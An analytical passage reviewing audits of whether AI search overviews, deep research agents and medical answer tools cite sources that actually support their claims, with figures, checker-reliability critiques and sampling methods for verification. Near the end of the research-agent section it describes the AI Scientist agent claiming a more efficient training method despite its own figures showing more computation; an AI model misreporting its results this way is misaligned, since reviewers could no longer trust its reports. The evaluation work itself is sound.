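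Nobody compared the missed facts with the sources. If they contained errors at the same rate as the checked facts, the 11% would hardly change, but the 41.9% would be too high, since some overviews would have passed only because the model missed their unsupported claims.

For the second step, two annotators relabelled 100 of the checker's verdicts, 20 for each label. After they settled their few disagreements, their labels matched the checker's in 98 cases. Both of the checker's errors favoured Google. Xu and colleagues weighted the results by how common each label was and estimated that the checker was 95.6% accurate.

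This estimate depends heavily on the 20 Clear verdicts, since the checker gave that label to 85% of all claims. The annotators disagreed with one of the 20, which is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from below 1% to about 25%. They also judged each claim against the pages the checker matched to it, so they may have missed support that the checker overlooked on another page.

The researchers did not download pages from YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and other social platforms, which often block automated collection. As a result, the checker would normally have labelled a claim that came from a video as Omitted. User-generated pages, most of them on such platforms, made up 14.2% of all citations, and YouTube was the site that overviews cited most often.

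Of the claims labelled Incorrect or Omitted, 59.9% came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If the missing pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. This is too generous even as a best case for Google, because a video cannot remove a contradiction on another cited page. The claim would only change from Incorrect to Ambiguous, which also counts as unsupported. Applying the assumption only to the Omitted claims gives an unsupported share of 6.7%.

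Weather forecasts caused a smaller problem. In the climate category, only 48.2% of claims had support, mostly because Google had taken temperatures and rain forecasts from live data, and the cited weather pages had changed by the time the researchers downloaded them. School closures caused similar errors in the jobs and education category.

For these reasons, WashU (2026), the university's summary of the study, calls the 11% an upper limit and the 41.9% a conservative figure. Both descriptions are reasonable given the missing and changing pages, but they do not account for the missed facts, the lenient treatment of Vague claims or the checker's tendency to err in Google's favour, all of which make the overviews look better than they were.

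Health had the highest support rate of any category, at 94.8%, but the figure comes from at most 74 overviews. The researchers had also instructed the model not to extract advice or recommendations to the reader. If the overview about pancreatic cancer had been in the sample, the checker might never have received the sentence about high-fat foods. It could also have approved the liver test ranges if the cited page gave the same numbers.

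### Credible sources with unsupported claims

Google's claim that "top web results" back its overviews is only partly accurate if it refers to the results that users see. The first page of results for the same search did not include 29.8% of the websites cited in overviews. Query fan-out may explain part of this, since a page can rank highly for one of the rewritten queries but not for the original.

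Websites that overviews cited from outside the first page of results had higher credibility scores, on average, than the first-page results. Xu and colleagues rated websites on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of credibility ratings by experts and the public. Reuters scores 1.000, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The first-page results averaged 0.611, compared with 0.732 for all websites cited in overviews and 0.758 for those cited from outside the first page.

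The difference comes partly from social media and other user-generated pages, which made up 41.4% of the first-page results but only 14.2% of the citations. It also depends on the rating scale. When the researchers repeated the comparison with three other scales, the gap in favour of the overviews was about as large on one, shrank to 0.01 on another, and was not significant on the third, which estimates reliability from the links between news sites.

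Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sources was largely independent of whether the claims had support. For example, the sources for business and finance were slightly more credible than those for health, but a smaller share of the claims had support (91.4%, compared with 94.8%).

Google therefore could not remove the errors just by choosing better websites, because the model can misread a good page or add information that is not on it. For the same reason, a reader cannot verify an overview by looking at the names of its sources. Montgomery, one of the researchers, said that "readers still need to check what they're told, even when the citations look trustworthy".

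A doctor or journalist who verifies an overview one day also cannot assume that someone searching on another day will see the same answer. When the same query produced overviews on different days, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases, and the set of cited pages was identical in only 0.24%. Many of the revisions were probably justified, because trending topics change quickly.

### From unsupported claims to unsupported answers

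When 11% of claims are unsupported, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim can be higher, because an answer can contain several claims. If each of an answer's *n* claims independently has the same chance *e* of being unsupported, the chance that all of them are supported is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Longer answers are therefore more likely to contain an unsupported claim.

Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims in 7,491 overviews, an average of 13.1 each. With an error rate of 11%, the formula gives a fully supported share of 0.89<sup>13.1</sup>, or about 22%. The actual share was 41.9%, almost twice as high, mainly because errors cluster, with several in some overviews and none in many others.

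Differences in length account for part of the gap. Overviews had from 0 to 64 claims, and short ones raise the fully supported share more than long ones lower it. If half of all overviews had 4 claims and half had 22, the average would still be 13 claims, but 63% of the short ones and 8% of the long ones would be fully supported, which gives 35% overall without any clustering.

The worst overviews are clearer evidence that errors cluster. If errors were independent, about one in 5,000 overviews with 13 claims would have support for fewer than half of them. Xu and colleagues found that 205 overviews, or one in 37, had support for fewer than half of their claims. Some of these may have been very short, and others were weather forecasts that the checker could not judge fairly. But errors in the forecasts do cluster, because one outdated page affects every temperature taken from it. A misread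 page can have the same effect in other overviews.

If errors cluster, one unsupported claim is a reason to doubt the rest of the overview. One supported claim is weaker evidence that the rest is sound, because most claims are supported even in overviews that contain an error. At least one claim was unsupported in 58.1% of overviews, and a reader who checked only one sentence in such an overview against its source would usually have missed the problem.

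### Oumi's audit for The New York Times

At the request of *The New York Times*, Oumi measured whether the overviews were correct, which Xu and colleagues did not do. Oumi used questions with known answers from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short factual questions that OpenAI created to test language models. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, OpenAI selected questions that at least one AI model had failed to answer, so they are harder than the name suggests.

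Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared each overview with the known answer. By this measure, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

Oumi also used its own automatic checker, HallOumi++, to test whether the overviews were supported by the passages Google linked to. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) gives results for the 1,609 overviews written with Gemini 3 for which Oumi could find every cited passage.

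Of these overviews, 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were correct and had support for every claim, the combination that Webb calls trustworthy. Another 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim. Of the 4,876 claims in the overviews, 67% had support.

An overview marked correct in this audit could still include false statements, because Oumi compared only its answer to the question with the reference. For example, an overview that gave a scientist's correct birthplace but added an invented prize would count as correct. The check for support also covered the added facts.

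Support from the cited sources was a useful sign of accuracy. About two thirds of the claims in correct overviews had it, compared with about half of those in wrong ones. A reader who checked a single citation in a wrong overview could therefore have picked an accurate one and found no problem.

The Decoder describes three errors from the *Times* report. In one, Google's system found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which listed Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but the overview said there was no record of his induction. In another, the system found the right tourism page for a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. In both of these cases, a reader could have corrected the answer by opening the source.

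In the third case, the overview gave the Bob Marley Museum's opening year as 1987 instead of 1986. It cited a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. A reader who checked these sources would have found a disagreement but needed another source to settle it.

#### The change from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3

The most widely reported finding was that overviews had become more accurate but harder to verify. The evidence that they had become harder to verify comes from 158 queries for which Oumi had usable overviews and citations in both rounds.

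| Overviews for the same 158 queries | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |

The 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 queries, although The Decoder reports them as shares of the correct answers. Among correct answers, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to about 60%.

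A fall from 52% to 38% is about 22 overviews. That is more than chance alone would usually produce in a random sample of this size, but the sample was not random. It contained fewer than 4% of the original queries, chosen by whether Oumi could collect the pages. Google's answers can also change within seconds, and the company may have changed more than the model between October and February. The comparison is a good reason to repeat the test on a larger scale, but it does not establish that Gemini 3 made citations worse.

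#### Google's objections and Oumi's reply

Oumi offers a platform for building AI models, including checkers like the one it used, and Webb's article about the audit advertises the platform. The company therefore benefits if people believe that AI answers need checking. Google has the opposite interest, and it has not published results that outsiders could compare with Oumi's.

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, said the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers and does not resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own version, which has fact-checked answers and about a quarter of the questions.

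Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. If the same is true of overviews, mistakes in SimpleQA's answers cannot explain most of the 9% error rate. Those mistakes do not affect the 67% figure, because the checker compared claims with Google's cited passages, not with SimpleQA's answers.

The reply does not address the other half of Google's objection. Both versions consist of difficult questions about isolated facts, so a similar score on both does not show how overviews perform on ordinary searches. Webb's figures measure overviews' accuracy on hard factual questions, not the error rate that a typical user encounters.

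Critics also asked how one AI system could judge another. Webb answers that a person reviewed a small sample of the verdicts and that Oumi used the results to estimate the uncertainty. In 25 overviews that had answered the question correctly, HallOumi made no false positive judgments and about 3% false negatives. At an average of three claims per overview, the sample contained about 75 claims. Because it included no wrong answers, HallOumi's performance on those remains uncertain.

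### Why the audits disagree

The two audits took place within about two months of each other, but they differed in almost every other respect.

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Trending queries | SimpleQA questions |
| Overviews checked for support | 7,491 | 1,609 |
| Average claims per overview | 13.1 | 3.0 |
| Text given to the checker | Cited pages in full, except social and video platforms | Cited passages, with page titles and addresses |
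| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi++ |
| Claims with support | 89% | 67% |
| Overviews with support for every claim | 41.9% | At least 39% |
| Correct answers | Not measured | 91% |

The type of search probably matters a good deal. Trending queries concern subjects that many websites are covering, and about half of those in the larger audit were about sports. If an overview gives the date of a popular match, several cited pages are likely to confirm it. SimpleQA questions are often about obscure facts that few pages mention.

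Oumi also gave its checker less text. When Google's link pointed to one paragraph and the supporting sentence was in the next, Oumi counted the claim as unsupported, while Xu and colleagues counted it as supported. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may have used other parts of the page, or pages that the overview does not list. The 67% therefore probably underestimates the share of claims that the cited pages support. It is closer to the share that someone would find supported if they followed each link and read only the passage it leads to.

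The checkers also used different categories. HallOumi++ has labels such as "inferred", "embellishment" and "common knowledge", and Webb does not explain which of them count as support. Xu and colleagues accepted inferred support under their Vague label. Neither team ran its checker on the other's overviews, so it is unclear from their data how much of the gap comes from the checkers and how much from the searches or the shorter texts.

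The audits found similar shares of fully supported overviews, 41.9% and at least 39%, but Oumi's overviews had a much higher error rate per claim and far fewer claims. If each overview made three claims, 67% of claims were supported and errors were independent, about 30% of overviews would be fully supported. That is not far from the 22% expected for the longer overviews in the other audit.

Both results contradict Google's statement, read literally, that overviews show only information supported by high-quality results. In the larger audit, about 5% of the claims would have lacked support even if every missing social media page had supported the claims in question. Neither team tested Google's weaker claim, that overviews do not generally hallucinate as other AI products do, because neither ran the same queries on other products. They did not test featured snippets either, so Google's comparison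 with them still relies on the company's unpublished results.

The audits also don't directly estimate how many wrong answers people receive. The Indian Express reported a figure of tens of millions an hour, based on Oumi's error rate and more than 5 trillion Google searches a year. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour. If every search produced an overview, Oumi's 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour. If only 13.7% did, the rate Xu and colleagues observed for trending queries, the result would be about 7 million. Both estimates are valid only if Google gets ordinary searches wrong as often as it did Oumi's test questions, which were chosen because an AI model had failed them.

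## Research reports written by AI agents, and how much of them a person can check

A deep research agent answers one request by searching the web many times and writing a long report with citations. Google's AI Overviews averaged about 13 claims in the larger audit, but an agent's report can contain more than 100 statements and cite dozens of pages. Most readers can check only part of such a report, so they have to choose which part.

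### What the agents do and what their makers promised

A simple RAG system retrieves documents once and writes its answer, while a deep research agent reads what it has found before deciding what to search for next. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) describes how Google's version worked at its launch in December 2024. The agent drew up a research plan for the user to revise or approve, searched the web, started new searches based on what it had learned, and repeated this for a few minutes before writing the report. An early misreading can therefore send later searches in the wrong direction.

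OpenAI and Perplexity released similar products in February 2025. In *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research*, Willison (2025) wrote that all three "do effectively the same thing". OpenAI's took 5 to 30 minutes per report, and Perplexity's took 2 to 4. Perplexity said its product "reads hundreds of sources" in that time, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has its own 'Deep Research' tool now too* (2025).

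OpenAI made the strongest promises about checking in *Introducing deep research* (2025). It described every report as "fully documented, with clear citations", and said this made the information "easy to reference and verify". It also promised "a well-documented, verified answer", which is a bigger claim than offering citations for the reader to check, because "verified" implies that someone has already checked the answer.

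In the same post, OpenAI warned that the tool could invent facts, draw wrong inferences, confuse rumours with authoritative information and fail to convey uncertainty. It said internal tests showed that the tool made fewer such errors than its existing ChatGPT models, but it gave no error rate. In February 2026, it added an option to restrict searches to trusted sites, although the agent can still misstate what those sites say.

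Google promised less at launch, when Citron presented the links as a way to "dive deeper", not as proof of accuracy. In a later announcement for developers, *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, Google called the model behind the agent its "most factual model yet" and said it had trained the agent to reduce hallucinations.

### DeepTRACE

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues audited five deep research agents and four ordinary AI search modes, all publicly available, for *DeepTRACE* (2025). They asked each system 303 questions. There were 168 debate questions that leaned to one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology, and included one about the most relevant models in computational hydrology.

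GPT-5 split each answer into statements. The researchers then built two grids for the answer, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the citation matrix *C*, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if it does not. In the factual support matrix *F*, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the answer cites it there. The two main measures come from comparing the grids cell by cell:

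- Citation accuracy = Σ*C*<sub>ij</sub>*F*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ*C*<sub>ij</sub>
- Citation thoroughness = Σ*C*<sub>ij</sub>*F*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ*F*<sub>ij</sub>

In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, four of which point to a source that supports the cited statement. Its citation accuracy, a measure close to citation precision, is therefore 4/7, or 57%. There are ten pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and the answer cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10. A statement counts as unsupported only if none of the listed sources support it. A reader may therefore follow a wrong citation and find no evidence for a statement that another listed source supports.

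| Agent, August 2025 | Statements per report | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 141.6 | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 52.7 | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 30.1 | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 23.9 | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |

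Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put citation accuracy at 40 to 80%. The lower end is uncertain because they give Gemini's figure as 50.3% in their table and 40.3% in their text. Even with GPT-5, the most accurate agent, a reader would have an average of about 200 citations to check per report, and its accuracy of 79% implies that about 40 of them are wrong.

A language model made all of the roughly 80,000 judgments about whether a cited page supported a statement. Two people repeated 100 of them, and the correlation between their judgments and the model's was 0.62, which the researchers call moderate. Small differences between the agents therefore mean little. The researchers' software failed to read about 15% of the cited pages, often because of a paywall, and a statement that relied only on one of those pages would have counted as unsupported.

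The highest rates of unsupported statements need particular caution. Perplexity's reports had about six citations each, so at 58% accuracy, three or four citations per report would correctly point to a source that supports a statement. But if 97.5% of relevant statements were unsupported, there would be only about one supported relevant statement for every six reports. Differences in how the researchers averaged across reports might explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it.

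#### One-sided reports

An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement on each side of the debate. Even by this lenient test, all five agents gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. GPT-5 Deep Research, for example, mostly argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and mostly argued against a ban when asked why it should not be.

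A one-sided answer is not always a fault, since someone who asks for the reasons on one side may want only those. But a reader who takes the report for a balanced review won't discover the missing evidence by checking citations. The agents used more cautious language than some search modes. For each agent, at most 19.6% of debate answers were both one-sided and strongly confident. Perplexity's ordinary search gave one-sided answers to over 83% of the debate questions and used very confident language in more than 90% of its answers.

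### Working links to pages that do not support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC tested 14 more recent models on 130 research questions. They ran each model in their own research agent instead of using the companies' finished products. For every citation, they tested whether the link opened, whether the page was about the same subject as the claim, and whether the page supported the claim's facts, figures and dates. A language model judged the second and third tests.

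| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Across the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims. Onweller and colleagues call the last figure factual accuracy, though it measures whether the pages support the claims, not whether the claims are true.

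Some of the researchers' scoring rules probably make the models look worse than they are. They applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even those the model hadn't meant it to cover. They also scored each citation separately, so two pages that each supported half of a sentence could both fail. A citation also failed if the judge was uncertain. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts while adjusting it, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. The figures are better evidence of a large gap between relevance and support than of the exact rate for any model.

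#### Links that do not open

The high rate of working links may not apply to commercial products. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links in reports from two of the earlier agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research cited 113 web addresses per question, and 18.5% did not open. OpenAI's agent cited 41, and 10.1% did not open. Of Gemini's addresses, 13.3% both failed to open and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. The researchers conclude that these pages probably never existed, although the archive misses some real pages.

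Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses and let them correct their citations before finishing an answer. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to below 1% for the other two. The tool does not check whether a page supports the claim that cites it, so a report with working links can still misstate its sources.

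#### Why a relevant page is weak evidence

Search systems choose pages largely by topic, so an agent can usually find a page on the same topic as a sentence, whether the sentence is true or false. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a treatment reduces a symptom. A search based on similarity of meaning can return a study that found no benefit alongside studies that found a benefit, because they all mention the same treatment and symptom.

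Readers could learn little about whether a page cited by GPT-5.4 supported a claim by checking that the link worked or that the page was relevant. All the links worked, so a working link was no evidence of support. Of the citations, 93.7% led to a relevant page and 47.7% supported the claim. If all the supporting pages were also relevant, 51% of the relevant pages (47.7/93.7) supported the claim. Finding that a page was relevant could therefore raise a reader's confidence that it supported the claim only from 48% to 51%.

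A number can also appear on the cited page without supporting the claim. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI agents that run their own experiments. Most of the unsupported numbers were real results that the agent had reported for the wrong experiment, measure or run. A program that only checked whether each number appeared in the agent's files accepted almost all of them. Someone who searches a cited page for "12%" can make the same mistake unless they also read what the 12% refers to.

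A failed check does not prove that a claim is false. The same study tried a stricter program that traced each number to the result it described. The claims this program approved usually had a traceable source, but so did most of the claims it could not approve.

### More searching and newer models

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, that an agent could make. When they raised the limit from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine, but they did not test this explanation directly.

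OpenAI had said at launch that its agent completed a larger share of expert tasks the more it browsed. Both findings can be true, because a longer search may help an agent complete a task while making it more likely to cite the wrong page for a sentence. The user would then get a more useful report that takes more work to verify.

There is less evidence about the newest products. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 360 reports from nine systems, including ChatGPT Deep Research running on GPT-6. They scored each report on its evidence (30% of the total), analysis, readability and how well it met the task. Their automatic evaluator agreed with people on which of two reports was better, or that they were equal, in 69 of 80 comparisons.

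Wu and colleagues checked sources only for claims that could affect the evaluator's judgment, and used the results to adjust the scores. The scores therefore compare the quality of whole reports but do not estimate the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. It is unclear whether that share has risen since the PwC test.

### A link from each key claim to its evidence

Rasheed and colleagues propose that agents link every key claim to the specific passage that supports it. Most citations lead to a whole page or document, so the reader has to find the passage first. Their proposed record would store an excerpt from each source, the reasoning from the excerpts to the claim, and a label for each connection, such as "supports" or "contradicts". They call a report auditable if an independent reviewer can verify it with far less effort than it took to produce.

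They propose four measures:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reviewer can trace back to a source.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source really supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

In their example, an agent answers a question about RAG with three claims drawn from four sources. A reviewer can trace only one of the three claims (33% coverage). One of the four citations is sound (25%), and the agent discloses neither of two contradictions (0%).

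The proposal would save the reviewer time finding passages, but not judging them. Suppose a reviewer wants to check 20 claims and needs four minutes to find each passage and one minute to compare it with the claim. Direct links would reduce the work from 100 minutes to about 20. These times are illustrative, since Rasheed and colleagues have not measured the saving. Part of the idea already exists, as OpenAI said in 2025 that its agent could cite specific sentences or passages.

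The usual objections are that better models will make such records unnecessary and that the records take too much time and computing power. Rasheed and colleagues reply to the first that readers need to know which source supports which claim even when the report is right. This is convincing, because a reader cannot tell in advance which reports are right. They reply to the second that automatic checks take milliseconds per claim, while experts can spend hours reconstructing what an agent did. But these checks can be wrong, and a mistaken "supports" label might discourage the reader from looking. The excerpt is more useful than the label because the reader can judge it directly.

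### Checking a random sample

Even researchers who study these systems often check only a sample. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces citation mistakes to individual agents within a larger system, evaluated at most 10 sentences per agent for each question because evaluating all of them was not feasible.

A reader can do the same with a single report. If a share *p* of its claims is unsupported, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For example, if 10% of the claims are unsupported, 29 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

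If all 29 sampled claims have support, the reader can conclude only that the share of unsupported claims in the report is probably below about 10%, because a share of 10% or more would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. A report with 142 claims could still contain several unsupported ones. To show that the share is probably below 5%, the reader would have to check 59 claims and find support for all of them. Showing that it is probably below 1% would take 299, which is more claims than most reports contain.

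Finding out that a report is unreliable takes much less work. At the error rates in the PwC test, a person who checked five random citations from GPT-5.4 would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one that did not support its claim. For Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the test, a person who checked 12 would have about a 96% chance.

The sample has to be random. A reader could number the claims and use a random number generator to choose which ones to check. Checking only the first page may give a misleading estimate because errors can cluster in one section, and so may checking only claims that look doubtful. The reader must also recognize unsupported claims. If they notice only 80% of them, the chance of finding a problem in the 29 checks falls from 95% to 91%.

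### Claims on which the conclusion depends

Checking a random sample of claims helps estimate how common errors are, but it doesn't show whether a particular unchecked claim is sound. If a report has 142 claims, a sample of 29 has a 20% chance of including the one that matters most. If that claim is a key figure, an error in it can reverse the report's recommendation, whereas an error in a background detail may do no harm.

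Suppose a report recommends opening a clinic because the town has 40,000 residents, has no competing clinic and does not require a special licence. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being unsupported, the chance that all three are supported is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that the recommendation depends on at least one unsupported claim. The reader can remove this uncertainty by checking those three claims.

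To find such claims, the reader can ask whether the conclusion would change if a claim were false. For these claims, the reader should also judge the source and look for contrary evidence. Wu and colleagues similarly checked the cited page for their important claims, then searched further if necessary.

Reviewers also need to check the reasoning that leads from a report's claims to its conclusion. Rasheed and colleagues describe a paper by the AI Scientist, an agent from the company Sakana that runs experiments and writes them up. The agent was trying to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its new method was more accurate but needed 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The paper still claimed that training had become more efficient, citing the gain in accuracy. A reviewer could have confirmed the accuracy figure and still missed the error,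 because finding it required comparing the conclusion with the original goal and looking for the figures on computation and time.

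## Medical answer tools and their published accuracy claims

Doctors use medical answer tools while treating patients, so they have much less time to check an answer than someone reading a long research report. Several research teams have tested whether the sources cited in medical answers support those answers. OpenEvidence and Pieces Technologies, two American companies that make AI tools for doctors or hospitals, have instead advertised examination scores, wide use or very low error rates.

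### SourceCheckup

Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford built SourceCheckup, an automated test of whether the sources cited in a medical answer support its statements. They released a first version of the study in February 2024 and published the final one in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

*Generating Medical Errors* (Stanford HAI, 2024), written by four of the SourceCheckup researchers, explains how SourceCheckup works. It generates questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, articles for doctors from the reference service UpToDate, and posts on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. It puts each question to a model, splits the answer into single statements and compares each statement with the sources in the answer. A statement is supported if at least one source backs it, and an answer is fully supported only if all its statements are. The first version covered five models, 1,200 questions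 and more than 40,000 statement-source pairs.

GPT-4 judged the pairs of statements and sources. To validate its judgments, the researchers asked doctors to review hundreds of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. This comparison favours GPT-4, because a consensus evens out individual mistakes, so it is easier to match than one colleague's opinion. A fairer test would measure how often GPT-4 and a single doctor each agreed with the consensus of the other doctors.

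GPT-4 with web search was the best of the five models, but about 30% of its statements had no support from any source it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The other four models often cited web addresses that did not work. Only about 10% of answers from Google's Gemini Pro had full support.

Web search largely removed the invented addresses, but the model could still cite a real page that didn't support its answer. One GPT-4 answer gave 360 joules as the recommended starting dose for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The cited source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use lower currents. Another answer included the claim that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, but the cited study had found no support for that assumption.

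For questions based on Reddit posts, 30% of GPT-4's answers with web search were fully supported. The Stanford researchers conclude that the models do worst for patients who ask without a doctor's help. They note that these questions often have no clear answer and draw on several areas of medicine. In the 2023 audit of search engines, citation recall was likewise lowest on essay topics that no single web page covered.

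The final version tested seven models. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), 50% to 90% of each model's answers were not fully supported, and about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported even with web search. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so these results do not describe current products.

### Later tests of medical citations

Newer models cite better sources, but there is less evidence that those sources support the claims more often. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT-4o in December 2024 and ChatGPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. Two urologists graded the answers against the guidelines in force at the time.

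The share of high-quality sources rose from 77.4% to 96.9%. The share of sources that fully supported the claims attributed to them rose from 80.1% to 86.4%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The number of fully accurate answers rose from 53 to 57, which could be due to chance. One answer still gave radiotherapy a broader role than the guidelines do.

Ekenci and Altan asked for references only after each answer, so the model may not have used the sources it cited. They also counted sources, whereas SourceCheckup counted statements. Their 86.4% therefore can't be compared directly with SourceCheckup's 70%, or with the support rate for health claims in Google AI Overviews.

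A stricter test is whether a doctor could verify an answer without opening another document. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 14 models sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models answered 222 questions and had to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, and a language model judged whether the quotations alone supported the whole claim. The table gives results for six of the models as shares of all their claims.

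| Model | Exact quotation attached | Fully supported by the quotation | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 scored 37.1% mostly because it quoted too little of the evidence it had read, not because it made claims up. When the researchers searched the sections it had read for better quotations, they found full support for 85.1% of its claims. A doctor would still have had to find the missing evidence, which the quotations were supposed to make unnecessary.

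### OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is one of the most widely used medical answer tools. A doctor types a question, which can include details about a patient, and receives a summary with linked references. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), two library staff at the University of Toronto, report in their review *OpenEvidence* that the company began with freely available US government material, such as publications from the Food and Drug Administration. By April 2026, it also had licensing deals with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, Wiley and Cochrane. Advertising funds the tool, which is free for verified health professionals in the United States and Canada.

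The company promises answers "grounded in the latest research, complete with references". Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, calls the product a search engine that always provides sources. Neither statement gives the share of claims that the references support.

The references can also change when a question is repeated. Martyniuk and McNeil asked the same question about cervical screening twice, four weeks apart, using the tool's longer report mode. The first report had 13 references and the second had 23, so a hospital that checks one report can't assume the check covers the report its doctors get a month later.

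OpenEvidence also promotes its popularity with doctors, claiming that more than 40% of US physicians use it daily. DataDrivenMed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* cites this figure but notes that no published method defines daily use. In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) announced in a press release that doctors in NOHARM, a study by Stanford and Harvard researchers, had chosen it more often than all other external AI chatbots combined. Eight days later, its competitor AMBOSS announced in *Independent benchmark* (2026) that AMBOSS's tool had ranked first in the same study, ahead of OpenEvidence. Both results can be true because the first measures popularity and the second measures the quality of clinical decisions.

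#### What an examination score measures

In August 2025, OpenEvidence announced that its AI had scored 100% on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise. In a later independent test, it answered 89.6% of examination questions correctly, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The two tests may have used different questions and different versions of the product.

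Neither score measures whether citations support an answer. In a multiple-choice examination, the grader checks only the chosen option against an answer key. If the correct option is a particular antibiotic, a tool that chooses it receives full marks whether it cites the relevant guideline, a trial of another drug or nothing.

On a medical exam, a tool that accurately cites an outdated guideline may choose the wrong option and receive no marks, even though its source supports the answer. Exams also supply the relevant facts about the patient and a short list of options, one of which is correct, whereas doctors have to decide which facts matter, and their questions may have no settled answer.

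#### Independent evaluations

The references in OpenEvidence's answers are generally real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 7.13% of 2,736 references from ChatGPT-5 were fabricated. Lotan and colleagues say they did not test whether the references support OpenEvidence's clinical claims. The answers averaged 33 citations each, too many for a doctor to easily check for support during a consultation.

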